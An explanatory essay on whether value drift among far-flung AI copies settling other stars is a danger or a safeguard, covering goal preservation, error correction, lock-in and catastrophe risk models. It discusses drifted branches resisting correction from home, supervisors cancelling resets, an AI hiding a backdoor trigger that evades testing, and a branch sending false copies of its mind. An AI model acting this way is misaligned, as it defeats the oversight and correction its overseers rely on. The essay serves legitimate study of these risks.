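# Whether value divergence among distant AI copies is a danger or a safeguard

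## What it means for distant copies of an AI to diverge in values

Value divergence among distant copies of an AI is a hypothetical problem about the very long-term future. If an AI ever settled other stars by sending out copies of itself, the copies would be too far apart to consult one another and might come to want different things. Some writers consider this a danger, while others consider it a safeguard because a civilization whose parts can disagree is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere. No such AI exists, so all the evidence is indirect and comes from engineering arguments, mathematical models, history, and experiments on current AI systems.

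The usual explanation for why an AI would spread to other stars comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). More matter and energy help with almost any goal, so a superintelligence (an AI that reasons far better than any human) with no serious rivals would have a reason to collect them. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend that planet better. The AI would use von Neumann probes, automatic spaceships that repair themselves and build more probes from whatever they find. Once one probe succeeded, the AI would need to do little more to get the rest. Bostrom expects a roughly spherical region of infrastructure to form and grow at some fraction of the speed of light.

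A settled star system would need a decision-maker, and a simple probe could not fill that role. The probe would therefore carry a copy of the AI, or build a receiver and receive one by radio. A *branch* is such a copy together with the region it governs, and is too far away for anyone to consult it before it acts.

### Delay and separation

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away, so a copy of an AI there that sent a question to the Solar System would wait 8.4 years for an answer. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a copy on one side would wait about 200,000 years for an answer from the other.

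A fast AI could do far more thinking than a person during these waits. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, points out that transistors can send signals orders of magnitude faster than human neurons. Nobody knows how fast that would let an AI think, but suppose it thinks 1,000 times faster than a person.

| Question sent from the Solar System to | Wait for the answer | The same wait for a mind 1,000 times faster |
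|---|---|---|
| Mars, at its farthest from Earth | 45 minutes | about a month |
| Proxima Centauri | 8.4 years | 8,400 years |
| A star 100,000 light-years away | 200,000 years | 200 million years |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 5 million years | 5 billion years |

On that assumption, the branch at Proxima does more thinking between a question and its answer than one person could have done since the invention of writing.

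Home can broadcast continuously, so the Proxima branch can know everything that home knew 4.2 years ago, but it can't consult home about anything urgent. If a decision can wait nine years, the branch can still ask, though it would go through 8,400 years of its own thought before the answer arrived. Whether a copy counts as a branch therefore depends on the decision as well as the distance, although a copy on the far side of the galaxy is a branch for practically every purpose.

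The loss of consultation matters because consultation is a good way to keep the parts of an institution acting on the same values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution with a very complex goal would do best to interpret that goal in one central place. The other AIs would then only need to want to do what the central interpreters want, and could ask them about unclear cases. But the speed of light limits the distance over which this arrangement can work. If each part of the institution instead keeps its own version of the values, they think AIs in different places are more likely to acquire slightly different values, which could lead to conflict.

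At the largest distances, the separation becomes permanent. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, no signal sent today will ever reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light-years away. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) distinguishes the affectable universe, the part we can still influence, from the observable universe. We can see many galaxies that nothing we send will ever reach, because their light left them long ago.

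*A Cosmic Archipelago*, a history of ideas about multiple universes, quotes the astronomer Arthur Eddington's forecast from the 1930s that each galaxy will become "a self-contained universe uninfluenced by anything outside it". Cosmologists would now say this of groups of galaxies, since gravity holds a small group such as the Milky Way and Andromeda together. Once two branches are in groups that have lost contact, neither can correct the other, trade with it or attack it. A third party between them might still hear from both for a while. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) gives criteria for whether two events have a causal future in common, meaning a later place and time that signals from both could reach. If the two branches' actions have no such future in common, nobody will ever be able to compare them.

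### Why an AI would want faithful copies

An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to make its copies as faithful as it could. The argument predates the worry about distant copies and began with a single AI considering changes to itself. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, from modification. In a talk on the same argument, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. Its later self would work against what its earlier self wanted, so the earlier self has a reason to guard against the change.

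An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals, which it pursues as ends in themselves, if it still has them later. It therefore has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom called this reason *goal-content integrity*. The argument doesn't cover subgoals, which any sensible agent drops when it learns that they don't work.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains why a very intelligent AI need not give up a silly goal. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and somebody prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It judges that question, like every other, by which choice leads to more paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

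The argument about later selves extends easily to copies. Because software can switch bodies and duplicate itself, Bostrom thinks that the survival of a particular machine need not matter much to such an agent, and that continuity of goals might be a key part of what survival means for it. On this view, a copy with the same final goals would serve as well as the original, but an AI that put a copy with different goals in charge of a star system would be giving that system to another agent.

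Perfect copies of an AI share a purpose only if their goals don't depend on which copy is pursuing them or where that copy is. Goals that contain words like "my" and "here" fail this condition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that even exact copies of a human brain could come into conflict, since each would pursue its own happiness.

Goal-content integrity applies to whatever goals an agent has at the time. Before launch, it gives the sender a reason to prevent changes to a branch's values. If those values change anyway, the branch has the same reason to protect its new values and to resist any attempt from home to restore the old ones.

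*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes this argument, denying that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational when it fails to take the means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent never fails in this way. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic responded with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue and is choosing something that will prevent it.

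Another participant put the disagreement in symbols, using V₀ for the agent's values now, Vₜ for its values at a later time t, and sₜ for the state of the world at t. An agent that chose its actions to maximize the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) would guard its goals, because it would judge the whole future by its present values. An agent that maximized the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ) would judge each moment by whatever it wanted at that moment, and would do best to give itself very easy goals at once. In the same exchange, Southan allowed that there may be good reasons to expect an AI to preserve its goals, and argued only that instrumental rationality alone doesn't provide them.

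The objection is much weaker for copies. When Marian loses her goal, nobody who holds it is left to be disappointed. An AI that launches an unfaithful copy keeps its own goals and has used up a probe on something that will not serve them. So the reason to want faithful copies seems stronger to me than the reason to want a faithful future self.

Omohundro and Bostrom both describe exceptions to goal preservation, in which agents deliberately change their own final goals. An agent may come to value keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or value revenge so that others will fear to harm it. It may delete a part of its utility function if storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. It may also change its goals because it already wanted to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds the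 case of a defeated system that accepts new goals rather than be destroyed, as long as they preserve some of its old ones. A branch that meets strangers might have reason to make several of these changes, while another branch, alone around a different star, has reason to make none.

### Four ways in which branches can differ

Two branches can behave very differently even with the same values. One might be at Proxima Centauri and the other at Tau Ceti, a star about 12 light-years from the Sun. Both left home with the same instruction to look after creatures that can feel, and both were allowed to refine it by honest moral argument.

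Two distant branches of an AI might share the same values and differ only in policy. The branch at Proxima builds habitats underground because the star emits violent flares, while the branch at Tau Ceti builds them in open orbit. If the two swapped places, each would do what the other had done.

Two branches might hold different beliefs about the facts. For example, the Proxima and Tau Ceti branches might each find small animals in an ocean under ice. The Proxima branch concludes from its tests that the animals feel pain, and leaves them alone. The Tau Ceti branch, which has worse instruments, concludes that its animals feel nothing and drains the ocean for water, though better data would have changed its conclusion.

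*Value drift* is a change in an AI's values that it would not approve of under its original values. For example, the Tau Ceti branch might spend ten thousand years supplying its habitats with metal and, in learning to mine well, come to want ore for its own sake. It keeps digging after the inhabitants have all they need, and eventually digs up the habitats. The Proxima branch has not changed in this way. Drift could also begin with a copying error. Error-correcting codes can make such errors very rare, but they cannot prevent changes that come from learning.

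*Reflective change* is a change in values through a process that the original values approve. For example, the Proxima branch might work through an argument that creatures have a claim to freedom as well as comfort, test the argument as its instructions recommend, and accept it. A Tau Ceti branch that had never met the argument would still keep its inhabitants comfortable and confined.

*Divergence* means a difference in final values, whether drift, reflective change or something else caused it. Differences in policy or factual belief do not count as divergence, although they can look just like it from several light-years away. An observer at Proxima who learns only that the Tau Ceti branch has drained an ocean cannot tell whether the branch was mistaken about the animals or stopped caring about them.

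Drift can be hard to tell apart from reflection even when the AI is nearby. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give three grounds for suspecting drift in an AI that has learned a great deal. Its wishes may plainly contradict a clear statement of the original values. A less-informed version of the same AI, given a short and faithful summary of those wishes, may be confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken. Or the AI's conclusions may depend on something that it thinks should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

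Two copies of an AI around different stars will almost certainly meet arguments in different orders. If the order affects where moral reflection ends up, their values could diverge even if each reasoned as carefully as its founders asked. A strict judge who distrusts conclusions that depend on the order of arguments would then have to suspect the values of both.

*Moral uncertainty*, or doubt about which moral view is correct, adds a further difficulty. The Proxima branch could know everything about its ocean animals and still not know whether painlessly killing one would wrong it. How an AI handles such doubt depends on how its designers wrote its goals. If the final goal is a fixed list of things to promote, then any revision of the list changes the final goal, and goal-content integrity gives the AI a reason to resist it. If the goal is to do whatever is right, the AI can revise its view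 of what is right and regard this as learning. Two branches that learned different lessons would still pursue different ends, so the term "reflective change" covers this case too.

### Lock-in and the long reflection

The opposite of continuing divergence is a future in which values stop changing. Forethought defines global *value lock-in* as an event that narrows the values powerful actors might hold. Before the event, they might come to adopt many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside that set. The definition is also meant to cover a lock-in that lasts for millions of years and then ends, for example when the civilization meets aliens.

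Ord defined lock-in differently in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, as what happens when key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman prefer a definition based on probability rather than ability, because it is often unclear who has the ability to change what. For example, a galaxy full of AIs built to dislike any revision of their values could in one sense revise them tomorrow, but they never will. This is plainly lock-in under the probability definition, while under Ord's we would first have to decide whether a built-in unwillingness counts as an inability.

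As its authors admit, the newer definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's first guess from a thoughtful society that has considered nearly every argument but would still listen to a new one. That distinction matters a great deal in a dispute about whether branches should be free to change their minds.

Lock-in can involve more than values. The same paper also counts it as a lock-in event if many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible. Launching branches could therefore preserve the possibility of different values while ruling out acting together.

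Some writers would like to postpone all irreversible steps. *The Precipice*, by Ord, discusses the *long reflection*, a proposed period in which a civilization first secures itself against catastrophe and then works out its values before it does anything irreversible with the universe. Sending out AIs that nobody can call back seems like a step that should wait until that period is over.

### The two positions

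Those who see divergence as a danger can point out that nobody can recall a branch. It has a star system's worth of resources, and news of its actions arrives years or millennia later, so the sender can rely only on the branch still wanting what the sender wanted. There may be billions of branches lasting billions of years, so even a tiny chance of corruption in each makes it nearly certain that at least one will be corrupted. Some acts, such as creating suffering on a vast scale or releasing a weapon that spreads from star to star, would be intolerable even if only one branch did them once. Branches that want different things also have a reason to fight, unlike faithful copies with a common purpose.

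The argument that divergence is a safeguard starts from the premise that whoever chose the AI's original values was probably wrong about something important. Every earlier generation has been, by the standards of later ones, and the study of which values to choose had hardly begun. Perhaps nobody alive at the time could have detected the mistake. If the values were copied faithfully, every branch would hold and defend the same mistake, and no one would want anything else. This would be a *correlated error*, a mistake that many branches make together because they share its cause. If branches can reach different conclusions, some regions may escape the mistake, and their inhabitants may notice it and tell the others.

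Both positions assume that someone will be able to choose whether the copies' values diverge. That depends on whether an AI could keep its copies' values alike if it tried.

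## Engineering arguments: whether copies can be kept alike, and what it costs

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), people could build institutions that pursue the same values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

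No state has come close, but states have weaknesses that an institution run by AIs could avoid. Rulers age and die, and their successors want different things. Armies and officials sometimes turn against the government they serve. An AI need not age, and an institution whose AIs shared its goals would not depend on supporters with goals of their own. It would still have to store its values without losing any detail and ensure that its AIs keep acting on them through millions of years of learning.

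Writing stores values poorly. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies that arrived after they died, and they recorded too little of their thinking for anyone to work out what they would have said. Forethought suggests storing whole minds instead, which later generations could start up and question. The stored mind might be a human brain emulated on a computer, or an AI that had spent a long time asking the founders what they meant and how they would decide awkward cases.

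### Keeping every bit the same

A stored mind is a long string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. Stray radiation or a hardware fault occasionally flips a bit, and over millions of years even rare flips add up. A simple protection is to keep five copies of every bit. At regular intervals the computer reads all five, takes the value most of them have, and writes it to any copy that differs.

Suppose each copy flips during an interval with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong only if at least three of the five flip. Any particular three flip together with probability p³, and there are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so for small p the vote fails with probability about 10p³. The exact probability is 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵. If p is one in a thousand, the vote fails about once in 100 million intervals.

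Unless the winning value were written back, the flips would accumulate until each copy was as likely to be wrong as right, and a vote among five such copies would be no better than chance.

Given enough time, though, an error will probably get through any fixed amount of redundancy. The economist Philip Trammell made this point in the online discussion of Forethought's paper and asked how much extra storage a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would need to have less than a 1% chance of any error over a billion years. Finnveden answered using a failure rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, and assumed one vote a day.

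| Copies of each bit | Chance that the vote on one bit fails on a given day | State of a petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Nearly every bit has flipped at least once |
| 3 | 7 × 10⁻²² | On the order of a million wrong bits |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻³² | A 99.99% chance of no error at all |

Voting doesn't help if an earthquake smashes the whole machine or somebody deletes the file. Finnveden therefore added backups at five separate sites. He supposed that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its backup on any given day, and that a site replaces a lost backup within a day. The chance that at least one backup exists at every moment for a billion years is then about 99.96%. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

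Longer periods require surprisingly little extra storage. Over a trillion years, the same arrangement would have about a 30% chance of losing all five sites on the same day. Raising both numbers from five to seven would cut the chance of any loss to less than one in a million and about double the storage. The calculation assumes a working civilization that supplies power and replaces old hardware.

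Simple repetition is also wasteful. According to the noisy-channel theorem, a result in information theory, a designer who stores long enough messages can make the chance of error as small as she likes while adding only a fixed multiple of extra storage. Repetition can protect calculations as well as stored data. The engineer splits a calculation into parts, runs each part on several machines and passes on the most common output. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report that a calculation of w steps then needs work proportional to w log w, which is manageable even when w is enormous. These methods require digital hardware, which stores separate values like 0 and 1 rather than a continuous quantity that could shift slightly without detection.

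A branch could do all of this without help from home by keeping the five copies in its own star system and holding the votes there. For an outside check, it could compare its record of the founding values with one broadcast from home. The broadcast's age wouldn't matter because the founding values don't change.

The calculation relies heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose that on any given day there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that a design flaw or hostile program corrupts every copy at once. Over a billion years, the chance of this is about 30%, however many copies there are. Forethought gives the example of a meteor that hits a computer and destroys every bit in it. The paper replies that events on this scale are rare and usually easy to notice, so the institution can replace what it lost. That is a good answer for meteors, but a weaker one for a software mistake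 that every site shares and that changes something nobody checks.

Trammell also objected to the amount of storage the copies would take up. A civilization that gave 24/25 of its storage to spare copies might lose out to less careful rivals, and even one with no rivals might accept some risk of drift in return for ten times as much usable storage. Finnveden replied that only a few files need this much protection, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. If those files made up a thousandth of a civilization's data, keeping 25 copies of them would increase the total storage it needs by only 2.4%.

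He also doubted that carelessness would help a civilization compete. Random errors might act more like cancer than like a gradual change of opinion, and might split the civilization into squabbling factions that a united enemy could easily conquer. A civilization with no rivals would probably have enough resources to maintain the copies anyway. If it were easily satisfied, it would have plenty left over to prevent unlikely disasters. If it always wanted more, most of the resources it wanted would be in space, so it would care a great deal about keeping its values until it could use those resources. He allowed an exception for a civilization that cares much less about the future than the present.

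### Why exact bits do not fix an AI's values

How well exact storage preserves an AI's values depends on how the AI holds them. If engineers could put them in a separate file that learning never changes, such as an explicit utility function, then preserving the file would preserve the AI's goals, as Finnveden said in the discussion of the paper. But people seem to hold their values as a mixture of rules of thumb, intuitions and habits of thought, all of which change with experience. If an AI's mind worked the same way, a branch could keep a perfect copy of the mind that left home while the mind governing the branch gradually changed. Experiments on today's AI systems can measure such changes, although nobody designed those systems to last for a million years.

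In *Re: correction Fermi 2*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2001) questioned Robert Bradbury's suggestion that advanced civilizations avoid founding colonies because colonies are likely to become competitors. He saw no reason why a long communication delay between the parts of a mind should make them hostile to one another. For the suggestion to hold in general, virtually every superintelligence would have to expect its distant copies to change enough to compete with it, and prefer no copy at all to a slightly imperfect one. It would also have to have no use for the extra matter and energy, and no way to send out probes that couldn't think for themselves. Yudkowsky expected the copies to be worth having even if small differences in goals built up.

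Learning is a more serious problem. The physicist Max Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, argued that an AI's reason to keep its goals can conflict with its reason to improve its model of the world. Goals refer to things in the world, and an AI with a better model may find that some of those things don't exist. In his example, programmers tell an AI to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Once it fully understands human beings scientifically, it discovers that there are no souls. It can then no longer work out what to do from its goal, even though no bit of the goal has changed.

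Two branches with this goal could easily diverge. One might decide that its founders had really cared about compassion, while the other decided that they had cared about churchgoing and filled its habitats with churches. Both would have exact copies of the instruction, but nothing in it would show which branch had understood it correctly. Storing the values in a separate file wouldn't help, since both branches' copies would be intact. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to any goal based on our present understanding of the world, such as making human life more meaningful.

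He thinks only goals stated in purely physical terms, such as maximizing the universe's computing capacity, would certainly stay well defined. He knows of no such goal that is also desirable, and suspects that a superintelligence could pursue one better without us. If he is right, the values that are easiest to keep alike in copies across a galaxy are not values we should want the copies to have.

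Tegmark supports his argument with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favored genes that spread, but it gave people feelings such as sexual desire and a taste for sweet food rather than a wish to spread their genes. Once people understood this, they invented contraceptives and diet sodas. An AI that understood itself well enough might likewise find its programmed goal banal and look for loopholes in it.

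This analogy seems weaker than the example of the souls. Evolution never gave people the goal of spreading their genes, so those who use contraceptives aren't giving it up. The analogy shows that a designer can fail to install the intended goal, in which case every copy would start with the same fault. An AI that had a goal would normally keep it, like the AI whose only goal was paperclips. The discovery about souls causes trouble even for a perfectly loyal AI, because its goal no longer determines what it should do.

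Bad reasoning could also make an AI act against a goal that never changes. In the online discussion, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a civilization that has permanently committed itself to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new device would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument depends on a flaw in reasoning that all the civilization's AIs share, and the device produces something else. The civilization could protect itself by committing to one particular device, but that device might already be flawed. If the branches of an AI all shared a flaw in reasoning like this, each would be safe only until it came across such an argument, and they would come across it at different times or never.

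### Remedies that a distant branch could use

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss how an institution might prevent drift even if its individual AIs sometimes changed their goals. Most of their remedies require someone to inspect and test the AIs, and restart them when necessary. Nobody at home could do this in time for a distant branch, so the branch would have to monitor and restart its own AIs. It could still have one central interpreter of its values, because light takes only hours to cross a planetary system. That would help keep the AIs within the branch consistent with each other, but not with those in other branches.

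The branch could carry a copy of the mind that left home and start it up only to judge important or unfamiliar cases. This judge would have had no experiences since launch, so it would have had no chance to drift, and the branch could consult it without contacting home. But somebody would have to tell it what had happened since launch, and the AIs best able to do so might be the ones that had drifted. If the Tau Ceti branch had drifted toward wanting ore, its AIs could describe every mine accurately and not mention that the inhabitants already have enough metal.

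Forethought suggests starting up many copies of the original and giving each the evidence and arguments in a different order, so that the judgment depends less on any one briefing. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and then all would discuss what to do. If they still disagreed, the institution would have grounds to suspect drift. A branch could also do this alone, but the method works better within a branch than between branches. Even if the Proxima branch presents its arguments in every possible order, it can't include one that only Tau Ceti has thought of.

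A majority vote among AIs works like a majority vote among bits. If each of five judges independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 0.9% of the time. But if all five accept the same misleading argument, the vote will be unanimous and wrong. Voting therefore protects a branch against random drift but not against a flaw its judges share, such as the one in Wei Dai's example.

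Frequent resets suit simple work. An AI that runs a mine could return to a well-tested state every night, since it needs little memory of the day before. An AI doing research may have to think about one subject for years. Forethought proposes that supervisors who spend much less time on the subject approve each of its new insights or designs. They might not follow everything the AI did, but they could stop it from doing anything catastrophic. Supervisors might also be able to read the AI's thoughts directly, if engineers learn to interpret the calculations inside it well enough. Forethought considers this more likely than not for an institution willing to pay for it.

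A branch can do all this itself, but only while some of those in charge still want to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognize that testers could drift too if they learn the same things as the AI they are testing. They reply that a few unaffected testers would be enough to raise the alarm and reset everyone else. In a branch, those few testers would have to be local. If every supervisor there had changed, nobody within light-years could overrule them, and they would have reason to cancel the resets to protect their new goals.

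Home could test the AI thoroughly before launch, in simulations of everything it expected the branch to meet. But an AI might behave badly only in situations that its testers could not produce. Forethought's example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes may be practically impossible, although anyone who sees them can check them by multiplying. An AI that intended to misbehave only when somebody showed it the primes would pass every test. Every branch will also have a long history that nobody at home has seen, and testers would find such a history difficult to fake because simulating it in full would take so much computing.

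Testing an AI is also harder when it is more capable than its testers. An institution can avoid this problem by never improving its AIs, but a branch might not feel able to wait. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that even an AI that controls the whole Earth might fear competition from extraterrestrials and hurry to build more powerful successors before it could fully check their goals. A branch that believed it had dangerous neighbors would face the same pressure, and its values might drift while those of a branch with no neighbors stayed the same.

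The most drastic remedy is to ban some lines of thought. If an argument repeatedly made AIs disagree with their less-informed copies, the institution could build simple AIs to recognize the argument and keep everyone else away from it. If a decision depended on the argument, it could choose a safe but second-best option. It could also halt all philosophy, or even technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an incoherent set of values could survive indefinitely if nobody were allowed to examine it.

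Wei Dai doubted that anyone could reliably filter out arguments that exploit a flaw in their own reasoning. He also thought philosophy was hard to separate from technology, since deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. Finnveden answered that the institution could be "unreasonably conservative". Under this approach, most AIs would do narrow jobs and a few would work on engineering, but none would do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. He said this seemed like a bad idea. Wei Dai replied that the feasibility of lock-in mattered less than how much it would sacrifice, because a method that gave up 99% of the universe's potential value would hardly be worth using.

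A ban needs less outside help than any other remedy, because a branch that does only what it has done before has little to interpret and few unfamiliar cases to put to a judge. It would still need enough technology to keep its hardware working, and it would be badly prepared for a disaster or an enemy that its founders hadn't imagined.

### How confident the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that AGI would make it possible to store complex values without loss, and that an institution with unchallenged military and economic power could survive disasters and suppress rivals other than aliens. They are less certain that anyone could build AIs with the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that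 an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to.

They are especially confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they consider the case for a probability of at least 20% fairly robust. These probabilities are judgments about whether someone could build such a society after a great deal of work. They don't cover whether the first AI to reach another star would have had that work done on it.

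Distant colonies would have to keep their values stable without outside correction, which is the part of the argument Forethought trusts least. Forethought nevertheless considers such colonies fully compatible with lock-in. If every expedition leaves with stable values, each can keep them without contact with the others. Two colonies that met much later might have developed different ways of pursuing the same goals, but they could settle the difference by a procedure that both had kept unchanged since launch.

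### Coordinating without messages

Faithful copies could also coordinate before they met. A calculation has the same answer wherever a computer performs it, so two copies of the same program that start from the same information will reach the same decision. A branch can therefore predict what another branch will do by working out what it would do in the other's place.

Suppose the Proxima and Tau Ceti branches both want somebody to settle an empty star between them, but a second expedition would be a waste. Each knows the distances and knows that the other reasons the same way. Without waiting years for a reply, both can conclude that the nearer branch, Tau Ceti, should send a probe.

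The method becomes less reliable as the branches' experiences diverge. A branch's decision is f(V, K), where V is its values, K is what it knows, and f is how it reasons from them. At launch the Proxima and Tau Ceti branches have the same V, K and f, so Proxima can predict Tau Ceti's decisions perfectly. Later, a disease breaks out in Tau Ceti's habitats, and Tau Ceti keeps its probe for an emergency. Proxima, unaware of the disease, still predicts that Tau Ceti will go, so it stays home and neither branch settles the star.

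The branches could reduce this problem by agreeing before launch to make joint decisions using only information that both are sure to have, such as the astronomical records they left with and broadcasts old enough to have reached both. Their predictions would then match, but they would have to ignore recent news even when it was important. In the example, the Tau Ceti branch would have to send its probe despite the disease.

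A change in V is worse. If Tau Ceti's values have drifted, Proxima will go on predicting the decisions of a branch that no longer exists, and may not suspect anything until it sees something unexpected. Near neighbors could limit the damage by regularly sending each other up-to-date copies of their minds. A copy sent between Proxima and Tau Ceti would be about a decade old when it arrived, but one from the far side of the galaxy would be 100,000 years old. A drifted branch might also send a false copy.

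For very distant branches, the surest solution is to freeze the part of each mind that makes joint decisions. Every branch could then predict the frozen part of every other, however long they had been apart. But if the inhabitants kept changing, they would eventually live under decision-makers whose values none of them shared. The founders could prevent that by freezing the inhabitants' values too, but that would be a much greater loss.

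### The trade-off between stability and reflection

The most reliable ways to prevent value drift also prevent reflective change. A judge frozen at launch learns nothing more about ethics. An AI that resets every night loses the good arguments it encountered that day along with the bad ones. A filter could let through only the arguments that deserve to change an AI's values, but whoever ran it would have to think those arguments through, which a ban on philosophy is meant to prevent.

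Most designers would probably want something less extreme than complete lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would need many of the same techniques as complete lock-in. Some values would require such exceptions, because they include an objection to being locked in. But if each branch reflects separately, the branches could diverge through a process their founders approved.

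How far they would move depends on whether careful reflection leads to the same conclusions from different starting points, which nobody knows. Forethought thinks all institutions that take philosophy seriously might end up behaving very similarly. This could happen if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Branches could then reflect freely and still become more alike. If reflection leads to different conclusions, the founders would have to choose between letting each branch reflect and keeping it like the others.

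The founders can therefore partly choose how far the branches diverge. If they ban reflection, the branches will probably stay very similar and keep any mistake in the original values. If they allow it, each branch has a chance to correct the mistake but may also accept a bad argument that a stricter design would have kept out. They would have to choose before launch, because dispersal is itself a form of lock-in.

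## Risk models: more branches as backups and as sources of disaster

People who favor settling other stars often argue that it would make civilization safer, because a disaster in one place would leave survivors elsewhere. This is right for many disasters. If an asteroid destroyed the branch at Tau Ceti, the branch at Proxima could send a probe to restart it. But some disasters might start in one star system and spread to all the others. Every new branch is another place where such a disaster could start, even if all the branches still have the values they left home with.

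### Disasters that could spread between stars

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that a civilization spread across the galaxy would almost certainly destroy itself eventually unless something governed all its star systems extremely well. He focuses on events that could ruin the future of a spacefaring civilization of any size, which excludes most familiar disasters. A volcanic eruption affects only one planet and a supernova can harm several star systems, but a large enough civilization would survive either.

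Three of the ten candidates on Stone's list matter most for an AI's branches. One is hostile self-replicating machines. Somebody might build a von Neumann probe that makes weapons as well as copies of itself and attacks any star system with signs of technology. He takes this example from the science fiction writer Charlie Stross, who stressed that it only has to happen once. The attack would keep growing without further help from whoever launched it.

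Another candidate is vacuum decay. Empty space may be *metastable*, meaning that it could fall into a lower-energy state if it got past a barrier. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* explains that the change would probably start in a small bubble where particles would be much heavier. A very small bubble would shrink and vanish, but a larger one would grow at the speed of light, so nobody in its path would see it coming. Atoms inside it would collapse. If a branch could create such a bubble, no other branch within the bubble's reach could defend itself.

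The third is a destructive superintelligence. Stone thinks that at the limits of technology it will be easier to destroy things than to protect them. A superintelligence that didn't care about its own survival could then use either of the other two methods, or a weapon nobody has thought of yet, and a well-meaning superintelligence elsewhere might be unable to stop it.

For each candidate, he estimated the chance that it is possible and the chance that it would end a galactic civilization if someone or something started it.

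| Catastrophe | Is it possible? | Would it end a galactic civilization? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, a hypothetical substance that converts ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Collapse of society or loss of value | 10% | 100% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
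| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

Stone acknowledges that these numbers are personal guesses. The 10% figures for speculative physics mostly reflect ignorance. He also expects the list to contain fewer than half of the real dangers, since asking people today to complete it might be like asking an ancient Roman how AI could bring down a modern civilization.

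The rest of his argument is about repeated chances. Suppose each star system has a probability p of starting such a disaster in any century. If p stays the same and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster among N star systems over T centuries is 1 − (1 − p)^(NT). However small p is, this approaches 100% as N and T grow. Stone concludes that if any of these catastrophes is possible, one will eventually happen. In the comments he added that the "probably" in his title meant a chance of just over 50%.

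### Ord's model

Toby Ord replied to Stone's post with a model that includes both the benefit of backups and the danger of disasters that spread. Each century, every settlement has a 10% chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the settlements. These events are independent. If any settlement survives the century, it can restore the others.

Civilization therefore ends only if every settlement happens to destroy itself in the same century, or if one of them destroys everything. With n settlements, the probability of the first is 0.1ⁿ, and the probability of the second is about n/1,000,000 when n is small. The total risk per century is roughly 0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000.

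| Settlements | Chance that all fail separately | Chance that one destroys all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.0004% | 0.0104% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 10 | Negligible | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | Negligible | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | Negligible | 63% | 63% |

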